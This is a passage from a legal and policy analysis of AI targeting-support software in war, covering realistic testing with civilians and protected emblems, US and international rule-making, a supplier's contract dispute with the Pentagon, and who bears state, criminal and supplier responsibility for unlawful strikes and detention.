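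A military learns little about civilian harm from trials that include no civilians. Both the ICRC and Schiff's bill call for tests with a realistic civilian presence, including how civilians act and react. A test range with ten tanks and an empty road shows whether the software can find tanks. A better range would also have tractors, buses, a wedding, and families leaving a bombed district with their belongings on the car roof.

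Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* describes two strikes that suggest what tests should include. In Kabul in August 2021, US forces watched an aid worker load water jugs into a car, mistook the jugs for explosives, and killed him and nine other civilians. In November 2023, an Israeli missile hit a family's car near Lebanon's border with Israel after they too had loaded water jugs, killing a grandmother and her three granddaughters. The article suggests that software trained to recognise car bombs may have flagged the cars, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how either military selected them. Tests should include civilians loading water jugs into a car whether or not software flagged these two, because people made the mistake in Kabul and a model trained on their judgements could repeat it.

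### Recognising protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical staff, vehicles and buildings that the Geneva Conventions protect. Their fixed shape and colour make them relatively easy for image-recognition software to learn. Yet according to *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise humanitarian workers and no standard for measuring whether they do. The article adds that the emblems appear to be missing from training data or treated as background.

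The paper proposes a pass-or-fail test in which the software fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would also confirm before deployment that the system had been tested against the aid organisations working in their region. The ICRC, perhaps with the UN's humanitarian office, would set up a working group on training data and common standards.

Passing such a test a few times would prove little. A system that passes all of 300 varied and independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 per cent, because a system with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The trials should include emblems that are dusty, half hidden or filmed at night. After Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen staff in April 2024, the Israeli military said the charity's logo was not visible on the drone's camera in the dark.

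Aid groups' own logos raise a further difficulty because there are many of them and most are not emblems under the Conventions. Aid groups can also resemble military units, since they may travel in convoys of armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds and have regular contact with armed groups. The absence of an emblem does not make anything a target. The school in Minab had no emblem and did not need one to be protected, so testers should also check that the software does not rate unmarked buildings as more suspicious.

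A strict rule would only stop the software from recommending the strike. One objection is that an enemy may misuse an emblem, but a commander with evidence that fighters were using an ambulance could still consider an attack. The commander would have to apply the law's safeguards, which normally include a warning before a medical unit loses its protection.

### Testing the person and the tool together

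A military can test how well a headquarters will choose targets with a tool by giving the same cases to two groups of trained staff, one with the tool and one without, at the pace it expects in war. It can also run the software alone on those cases. If the group with the tool approves more civilian sites than the other group, the tool is making decisions worse, however accurate it is by itself.

The ICRC wants tests to consider how people use the system and whether they rely on it too much. Schiff's bill says testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject recommendations, so the Pentagon could leave this out. Just Security says the bill requires an assessment of how people and machines interact, which is stronger than the bill's wording.

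The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would ban autonomous weapons that kill without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the ban only if the system's error rate is no higher than that of "trained human operators performing equivalent functions under equivalent conditions". This standard does not apply to software that recommends targets. It would suit such software well, but applying it requires a documented human error rate, which militaries seldom have.

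It also needs a large test. If software makes 5 mistakes in 100 cases, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent, so the test could not distinguish it from staff who err 5 or even 10 per cent of the time. With 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, the range narrows to about 4 to 7 per cent.

A single error rate can also hide differences in the kinds of mistakes staff and software make. Suppose each gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. The staff miss 40 rocket launchers and nominate 10 civilian sites as targets, while the software misses 10 launchers and nominates 40 civilian sites. They are equal under Slotkin's standard, although the software endangers four times as many civilian sites. A military should report the two kinds of error separately and require the software to match its staff on both.

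### The bills in Congress

Several U.S. senators besides Schiff and Slotkin proposed rules for military AI in 2026. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* in June. Mark Kelly proposed a bill on "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed one on certifying and testing AI-enabled weapons. The bills differ most in whether they cover software that recommends a target but is not part of a weapon.

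| Sponsor | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | No | Bans AI from launching nuclear weapons, from surveillance in the United States without an individual legal basis, and from autonomous killing without appropriate human judgement |
| Schiff | Only as part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system | A named commander accountable for each engagement, records of how targets were chosen, and realistic tests |
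| Gillibrand | Yes, expressly | Testing, legal review and a senior official's written approval before operational use |
| Kelly | Mainly concerns weapon systems | Design and training that let operators understand and control the use of force, and records of targeting decisions |
| Coons and Reed | Mainly concerns autonomous weapons, but sorts AI capabilities by the human judgement they need | Testing throughout a system's life, with exemptions for some systems |

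Gillibrand's bill would do the most to close the gap in US rules. It classifies AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that merges intelligence or recommends targets, as a "high-consequence" application. Before such an application could go into operation, an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested it, completed a legal review and documented how it fails. The Pentagon would normally have to give Congress 15 days' notice, but in extraordinary circumstances it could notify Congress up to 48 hours after deployment.

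Schiff's bill has stronger tests but a large exemption. Like the Pentagon's directive, it classifies a weapon that finds and ranks targets for an operator as semi-autonomous. The bill would exempt such weapons from advance review if they cannot also operate autonomously, but its general testing requirements would still apply to them. Software like Maven, which produces target lists for people to act on with many different weapons, may not count as a weapon system.

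Kelly also joined the Republican senator Tom Cotton in proposing a study of how AI affects the skills of the people who use it. The study would identify which jobs are most affected and when AI makes people perform worse.

In the House, a bipartisan group of three members introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that, for its first five years, the act would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This is one of the few proposals that address the evidence a reviewer sees. But a non-AI source can also be wrong. The old Defense Intelligence Agency record that labelled the school in Minab as military was one such source, and it would have confirmed the target. The rule would work better if it required a recent source that the software had not already used.

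### The 2027 defence authorisation act

Most of these bills had little chance of passing alone, so their sponsors tried to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, with text based largely on the Coons and Reed bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted that text, and the draft also included substantial parts of Kelly's bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, describe his contribution as a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

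The Senate draft covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. Commanders and operators would have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". This requirement suits a drone in flight but not a system that only produces target lists, because that system uses no force for an analyst to terminate. Other parts of the draft fit support systems better. The military would have to train staff to question and override outputs, keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and log failures and near misses in a central repository. It would also sort systems into two tiers according to the human judgement needed to limit risks to life.

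The House proposal is broader but less detailed. Its Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports or materially influences decisions on the use of force. The 2023 version of the directive applies only to weapon systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes language that names operational planning, target development and weaponeering. The policy would have to address testing, training, records and human intervention, but the Pentagon would write the rules. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supports oversight but worries that the restrictions may not loosen quickly enough as the tools improve.

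The best law would combine the House's coverage with the Senate's requirements. Neither text limits how many targets a headquarters may approve or specifies how much time a reviewer needs. Just Security also found that none of the Senate bills systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before the military deploys an AI system, or addresses how to investigate harm that AI contributed to.

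On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the compromise text that leaders of both parties had negotiated, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The committee's announcement does not list the AI provisions that survived. The earlier drafts show what each chamber wanted, but negotiators can drop or rewrite anything in them, so they do not establish what the Pentagon will have to do.

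The Senate draft would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Britain and the United Nations

The United Kingdom is a party to Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. Its army is building the kind of system that raises the question of how much Article 36 covers. British forces tried out Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch, its promoters presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality. The government's 2025 defence review also included plans for a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors, commanders and weapons by 2027. Because the web would connect software directly to the forces that strike,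 even a fairly narrow reading of Article 36 should cover much of it. Britain has argued that existing law is sufficient and has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 on military AI in December 2024. It asked the secretary-general to collect the views of states and others, which prompted the ICRC's submission. A second resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 among states, companies, researchers and campaigners. Participants in such exchanges can identify areas of agreement but cannot adopt binding rules.

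For those exchanges, Human Rights Watch called on states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they had set standards for reliable data, human control and transparency. It also asked for a process to develop common practices for testing and legal review. The moratorium would clearly cover a tool that proposes names for a strike list, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that only warns a crew of a nearby school, since that warning informs a targeting decision but serves to protect civilians.

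Decision-support systems are largely absent from the older talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft text under discussion in 2025 described an autonomous weapon as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can select and engage a target without human intervention. Support software could therefore count if it fed target profiles directly into a weapon, but not if it produced a list for a commander to read. Human Rights Watch treats the subjects separately and wants a separate treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC wants the wider discussion of military AI to cover the proposed limits on such weapons as well, to avoid a gap between the two.

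States have also made voluntary commitments, including a US-led political declaration and statements from several international summits on responsible military AI. Human Rights Watch objects that their abstract language about "responsibility" can obscure duties states already have.

### What a supplier's contract can do

Companies that supply AI can also set limits on its use, and in February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, fell out with the Pentagon over such limits. Anthropic wanted contractual safeguards against mass surveillance and against weapons that kill without a human decision, but the Pentagon refused. According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, the Pentagon said its existing guidelines already prohibited both uses, while Anthropic doubted that they were free of loopholes.

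The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ended its contract, and federal agencies were told to cut ties with the company. Anthropic sued over the designation. The Pentagon made an agreement with OpenAI, a competitor.

Both sides have good arguments. On the Pentagon's side, an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters, Congress and the courts for how its forces fight. A commander also needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool mid-operation over a disagreement about what the contract allows, and a military with eight suppliers would struggle to follow eight sets of limits. On Anthropic's side, a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and companies can normally decide what they sell and on what terms. The Pentagon can also rewrite an internal guideline whenever it likes, so a limit in a contract may last longer.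 If the guidelines did prohibit both uses, putting the same limits in the contract should have been a small concession for the Pentagon.

Whoever was right in the dispute, a company's terms are a weak safeguard because the customer can switch to another supplier. Slotkin argues that the dispute might not have happened if the limits had already been law. A statute would also apply equally to every supplier.

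The disputed limits would have had little effect on targeting support. Claude reportedly helped staff use Maven in the Iran war while people approved the strikes, which neither limit would have prevented. A contract for such software could more usefully require the supplier to give notice before changing a model, report its error rates by terrain and type of target, and keep the records that investigators would need. It could also specify whether the supplier or the military checks for outdated intelligence, which seems to have been unclear before Minab.

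### A new treaty or better use of existing law

Supporters of a new treaty argue that the existing rules are too general to control these tools. The duty to do "everything feasible" sets no minimum time for checking a target, and Article 36 leaves states to decide whether a support system needs a review. A treaty could require reviews, minimum tests and records for all targeting software. It could also state that a force cannot excuse skipped precautions by citing time pressure it created itself, which is how Human Rights Watch already interprets the law.

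The main objections to starting with a treaty are that negotiations could take too long and key states might not join. Talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, began more than a decade ago and proceed by consensus. The United States and Israel, whose use of targeting software is the best documented, never joined Protocol I and might not join a new treaty either. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because states would have to show inspectors classified software and target files. A weak treaty could do harm if governments treated anything it left out as permitted.

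The strike on Minab also shows the limits of new prohibitions, because existing law already required planners to verify the target. There was no procedure to enforce that duty, and a government can adopt one on its own within months. It could require a recent image of every fixed target and a legal review of every tool that nominates one. Allies that share targeting data could require the same checks before accepting each other's target lists.

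For most support systems, then, applying existing law better is likely to provide more protection sooner. The ICRC also starts from existing IHL and would add new instruments where particular uses require them. The best candidate for a binding international rule is its proposed ban on feeding target profiles of people directly into autonomous weapons. Because the ban concerns a specific technical link, it would be clearer than a general duty to keep humans in control. States could also add it to a treaty on autonomous weapons without negotiating rules for all military support software, including map-reading tools.

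## Who answers for unlawful deaths and detention

When an armed force kills or detains someone unlawfully, its state owes reparation. The people who made the decision may also have committed a war crime, and their commander may be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish it. These rules apply whether or not the force used software to help make the decision, as Just Security points out. A criminal conviction usually requires proof of what the accused was thinking, but a state can be responsible without such proof.

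### The state's duty to repair

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable, if the case demands it, to pay compensation for violations. The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, contains almost the same rule. The rule covers acts by soldiers who disobey orders. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' conduct in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whether or not they had exceeded their instructions, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million.

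Money is only one form of reparation. A state that unlawfully interns someone must release them, and it may also have to correct the watchlist entry that led to the arrest.

When an officer uses decision-support software, the officer's act counts as the state's. The state cannot pass responsibility to the software, because a program is not a separate actor. The nearest legal excuse is force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to obey the law. A wrong recommendation does not make compliance impossible, since staff can check it or decline to attack.

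If analysts made every feasible check but still relied on wrong output from the program, the state may have met its duty to verify the target. In that case, it owes the victims no compensation under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I.

The rules are hard to enforce against states. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form, so Iran cannot sue the United States there over the school in Minab without such consent. National courts usually grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. Victims often depend on voluntary payments, which governments can make without admitting a violation.

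### When a mistaken strike is a war crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes in Article 8. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Another, which the Statute applies only to international conflicts, is launching an attack knowing that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm. The word "clearly" makes this crime narrower than the ordinary proportionality rule, so an attack can be unlawful without being criminal.

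Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge unless the Statute says otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The ICC has read that phrase to require near certainty, according to Coco (2026) in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*.

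Corn (2024) notes in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that the law almost always defines crimes of attack by conduct rather than result. An officer who deliberately fires at civilians can be guilty even if he misses. An officer who kills thirty civilians in the honest belief that they are soldiers is not guilty, because Article 32 of the Rome Statute excludes responsibility when a mistake of fact means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe an officer who claims to have made an absurd one.

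Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of a war crime. A reckless person foresees a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway, whereas a negligent person fails to see a risk they should have seen. Additional Protocol I requires states to prosecute wilful attacks on civilians that cause death or serious injury. In its commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC interprets "wilful" to include accepting the possibility of the result, and the Yugoslavia tribunal followed this reading in the Galić case. Coco contrasts this reading with the Rome Statute, which does not generally accept recklessness.

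A good reason for the stricter standard is that every attack carries some risk of error, so a loose test could turn ordinary decisions under fire into crimes. But an officer who does not care whether a house holds fighters or a family is almost as blameworthy as one who knows it holds a family, and requiring that the risk be unjustified protects officers who had no time to check.

The outcome can therefore depend on which court hears the case. The UN mission that investigated Minab found that US forces were reckless about what the building was. If prosecutors proved that a particular officer was reckless in this way, a court following Galić could convict, but the ICC probably could not.

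### One careless approval

Suppose software labels a house as an enemy command post, and an officer approves a strike after looking at the label for 20 seconds. The strike kills the family of five whose house it was. The target was not urgent, and the officer could have taken a minute to open a recent image that shows children playing outside.

The officer skipped a feasible check, so the state is responsible for breaching the duty to verify. The state remains responsible in every version below, but the officer's criminal liability depends on the facts of each.

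| What the officer knew or did | Under Article 30 | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the label without thinking about error | No war crime | No war crime, because this is negligence |
| Knew that one such label in ten was wrong | Probably no war crime | Possible conviction, since a quick check was available |
| Read a warning that the record was ten years old | Probably no war crime | Stronger case, because the warning concerned this house |
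| Read a report that only a family lived there, and believed it | War crime | War crime |
| Was told by a colonel to approve 300 targets by midnight | No war crime if the officer still believed the label | Weaker case against the officer, stronger against the colonel |

A known error rate of 10 per cent is evidence of a risk that a house labelled as a target is civilian, but it is far from making that nearly certain. If nine labels in ten were wrong, judges might not believe an officer who claimed to have trusted the label. The ICC's Elements of Crimes, which guide its judges, allow them to infer intent and knowledge from the circumstances. Judges could draw the same inference if the officer had switched off the system's warnings to avoid learning what a target was.

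An order to hurry does not excuse someone who knows the target is civilian. Article 33 of the Rome Statute allows a defence of superior orders only if the accused had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The exact wording would also matter in judging the colonel who gave the order. "Finish by midnight" may show recklessness, while "Approve them all, whatever the files say" comes closer to ordering attacks on civilians if the colonel knows that some files describe families.

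An officer who escapes a war-crimes charge may still face military justice. US military law, for example, punishes neglect of duty. After a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges. It concluded that they had not known they were attacking a hospital.

### What a commander should have known

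Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control. The prosecution must show that the commander knew, or "should have known" in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes. It must also show that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, or to report them for investigation. The test is narrower for civilian leaders, who are responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

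These rules concern crimes by people. A commander who knows that a tool is wrong one time in ten should expect mistakes, but an honest mistake by a subordinate is not a crime. The error rate becomes more incriminating when the commander can compare it with how often staff reject the tool's recommendations. If reviewers have approved the last 1,000 without rejecting any, a commander who sees this should realise that the review is not working, and can slow the approvals, audit a sample or suspend the tool.

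A commander's liability under Article 28 for doing nothing again depends on whether recklessness is enough to make the reviewers' conduct criminal. If it is, some of the reviewers may have committed crimes that the commander should have stopped. Under the stricter reading, there may have been no crime to stop.

A prosecutor could instead charge the commander directly. If 10 per cent of the targets are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 50 unchecked strikes include at least one wrong target is 99.5 per cent, so the commander is almost certain that some strike will hit civilians. The defence would answer that each strike was aimed at a supposed fighter, and that any commander in a long war can be equally certain of some mistake. That is a good answer when the mistakes are unavoidable, but it is less persuasive when a five-minute check would have caught most of them. Even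 then, a conviction on these figures alone is unlikely, because guilt under Article 30 depends on what the accused intended and knew.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that courts should treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would be responsible for these systems much as they are for soldiers, and developers, procurement officers and operators could be responsible too. Coco objects that software cannot commit a crime, because it has no intent, and that controlling a tool differs from commanding a person. This objection is convincing under the law as currently written. The new category is also less necessary for decision-support systems, because human subordinates already review and approve their output.

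Courts may have to consider some of these questions in cases about Gaza. The ICC's 2024 arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, allege that both men are responsible as civilian superiors for intentional attacks on civilians. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) suggests that judges assessing those attacks might have to examine the use of AI targeting systems. The allegations are unproven, and the court would need custody of the accused to hold a trial.

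### Detention on the strength of a score

Suppose the officer signs an order to intern a shopkeeper because software gave her a threat score of 80. The officer does not read her file, which contains no individual reason for holding her, and she spends eight months in a camp without a review. If the conflict is international, the state has broken the Fourth Geneva Convention and must release and compensate her.

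The officer may also have committed the war crime of unlawful confinement under Article 8(2)(a)(vii). In the Čelebići case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that confinement is unlawful if the captor has no reasonable grounds to consider it absolutely necessary for security, or denies the detainee the required review. The tribunal limited the crime to people with real power over the detention, so a guard who only locks the gate is not automatically guilty. It upheld the conviction of a camp commander who could have released prisoners.

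Intent may be easier to prove for the detention than for the strike on the house. The officer who approved the strike was wrong about who was inside, which was hidden, whereas the officer who signs the internment order knows that nobody has given a reason for holding this woman. If that officer believes a score is reason enough, the mistake is mainly about the law, and such mistakes rarely excuse anyone. The officer also has months to correct the mistake, and each missed review makes it harder to claim ignorance.

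If the officer had read a detailed but false report that the shopkeeper hid explosives, he or she would have had reasonable grounds to confine her, though the confinement might still be mistaken. If a superior had ordered 100 arrests a month, investigators should turn to the superior. If a board had ordered the shopkeeper's release and the officer had ignored it, the case against the officer would be much stronger.

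The Rome Statute has no equivalent war crime for non-international conflicts. Prosecutors could instead charge imprisonment as a crime against humanity, but they would have to prove that it was part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

People who build a detention tool may also be liable. In one of Coco's scenarios, an intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and knows the government could misuse it. The government then rounds up and arbitrarily detains members of a flagged group. Whether the officer is an accomplice depends on whether the law requires a purpose of assisting the crime or only knowledge.

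### Suppliers as accomplices

Most cases against the staff of companies that supply targeting software depend on the same question. *Contemporary accomplices*, an October 2026 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, considers whether these providers could be liable under the Rome Statute. The relevant provisions are Article 25(3)(c), which covers people who assist a crime, and Article 25(3)(d), which covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose.

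Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A software engineer usually wants to keep a customer or improve a product, and few would want civilians to die. Customary law, as several other tribunals have applied it, may require only that the helper know they are assisting a crime.

Article 25(3)(d) is more promising for prosecutors. An intentional contribution is enough if the person knows that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco gives the example of a supplier who provides or maintains an AI system knowing that the client will use it for crimes. But the prosecution must identify a group with a common criminal purpose. Officers at a headquarters who approve targets carelessly may not share such a purpose, and if they made honest mistakes, there is no crime for the supplier to assist.

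A supplier's knowledge is hard to prove because the strikes are secret and the supplier may see only technical data. That may be changing. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) says that many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from suppliers while in use, and that militaries without enough technical expertise may rely on suppliers' advice. An engineer who sits with the targeting staff, hears that they are knowingly bombing families and adjusts the software so that they can do it faster knows a great deal about the strikes, unlike one who sold a mapping program five years ago.

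Courts have convicted suppliers before. Gauld (2025), in *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict*, cites the trial of the head of a company that supplied Zyklon B, the poison used in Nazi gas chambers. Zyklon B was also an ordinary pesticide, so the case depended on his knowing that the buyers were using it to kill people. Targeting software also has lawful uses, and its suppliers will seldom know so clearly that buyers are using it to kill unlawfully.

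Jurisdiction is another obstacle. The ICC tries people, not companies, and normally only for crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by its nationals. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined, but Palestine has. An American engineer could therefore in theory face charges over a strike in Gaza, though the United States would be very unlikely to hand the engineer over. Some national courts can try foreign crimes under universal jurisdiction, and Gauld cites the Swedish trial concerning Lundin Oil. Gauld finds that universal jurisdiction was briefly a powerful tool against companies in the United States, but that hostility from the executive and the courts has weakened it.

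Greater liability for suppliers should not reduce the duties of the states that buy from them. Bruun and Goussac (2026) warn in *Collaboration without over-reliance* that states may depend too much on industry to make military AI "lawful by design". Someone in the headquarters still has to carry out the checks, even if a system's design can make them easier.

### Records an investigator needs

Investigators of the strike on the family's house would have to reconstruct what the officer saw and did. The file should include the data as they stood at the time, including the age of each image and any correction in another database, as well as the model version and its settings. The military should also keep a copy of that version that investigators can run.

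The most important record for judging the officer's guilt is the output exactly as it appeared on the screen, because a warning displayed across the label might show what the officer knew, while one stored only in a database does not. The log should also show how long the officer had the file open, which sources they consulted and what reasons they gave before the strike. The military should also keep refused recommendations, objections from lawyers and orders about pace, because these may show that the problem lay with a superior. For an internment, the file should also include the reasons given to the detainee, the result of each review and the name of the person who could order release.

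Investigators do not always need to know how a model reached its result. Even if nobody can explain why a model labelled a house a command post, the guilt of an officer who acted on that label depends on what they believed about it and what they had learned about its reliability. The model's inner workings matter more when the suspect is a developer accused of hiding a known fault.

Good records can also clear people. If the log shows that the officer opened the latest image, and the family was not visible in it, this rebuts the accusation that the officer took only a cursory look.

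Records are useful only if investigators can get them. Wells (2025), in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, explains that armed forces classify almost everything they collect and usually have no legal duty to share it with prosecutors. Officials normally ask an ally's permission before passing on information it supplied. Gaps in the record of who handled a file can lead judges to exclude it, and keeping evidence from the accused can make a trial unfair. Prosecutors at Nuremberg had hundreds of tons of German documents because the Allies occupied the country, but an investigator today may have to ask the headquarters that carried out the strike for its logs.

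Responsible Statecraft, a US foreign-policy magazine, proposes independent investigations with binding access, modelled on those for air accidents, and mandatory disclosure about the algorithms used. These measures would help most with finding causes and fixing procedures. States would probably resist opening secret target files to outsiders, but they could start with a national investigator who has security clearance and does not answer to the commander under investigation.

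### Whether AI creates a gap in responsibility

Scharf and Bazzy argue that decision-support systems are creating a "dangerous accountability chasm". Many people contribute to a decision, and each can blame someone else. The developer did not choose the target, the analyst trusted the developer, and the commander trusted the analyst. Bechrakis (2026), in *Code of War*, asks a similar question about the accountability of private companies that shape the use of force long before a battle. The ICCBA, which represents lawyers at the ICC, commented that a draft policy from the court's prosecutor did not sufficiently explain how to attribute crimes involving opaque AI.

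Others deny that accountability gaps are inevitable. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) treats targeting mistakes as a series of linked human and machine errors, and argues for accountability across the whole system that produced them, not only for the last person to act.

For the state and for anyone who knowingly attacks civilians, existing law is sufficient and only proof is missing. An officer who reads that a family lives in a targeted house and approves the strike anyway is guilty under that law, and a saved copy of the screen could prove it.

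The claim is wrong about carelessness. In the first version of the case, a perfect record would show only that the officer looked at a label for 20 seconds and believed it, which is not a crime under Article 30. Better evidence cannot close that gap in criminal liability. The gap also exists without AI, as the Kunduz case shows, but AI-generated target lists may widen it by giving many more officers an honest reason to believe something false.

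In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) calls for rules that reach beyond individual human intent. The argument concerns autonomous weapons, but it raises the question of whether to adopt strict liability, under which a court could convict someone without proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy rightly reject this approach. It could send an officer who made every feasible check to prison, and it might discourage armed forces from using even software that warns of civilians.

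A national offence of recklessly approving an attack on civilians would cover an officer who knows the system makes errors and has time to check its output but does not. It would not require states to amend the Rome Statute. For deaths caused by negligence, military discipline and state compensation are more suitable than a war-crimes trial. States could also compensate victims' families without waiting for a conviction, since a family's losses are the same whatever the officer believed.
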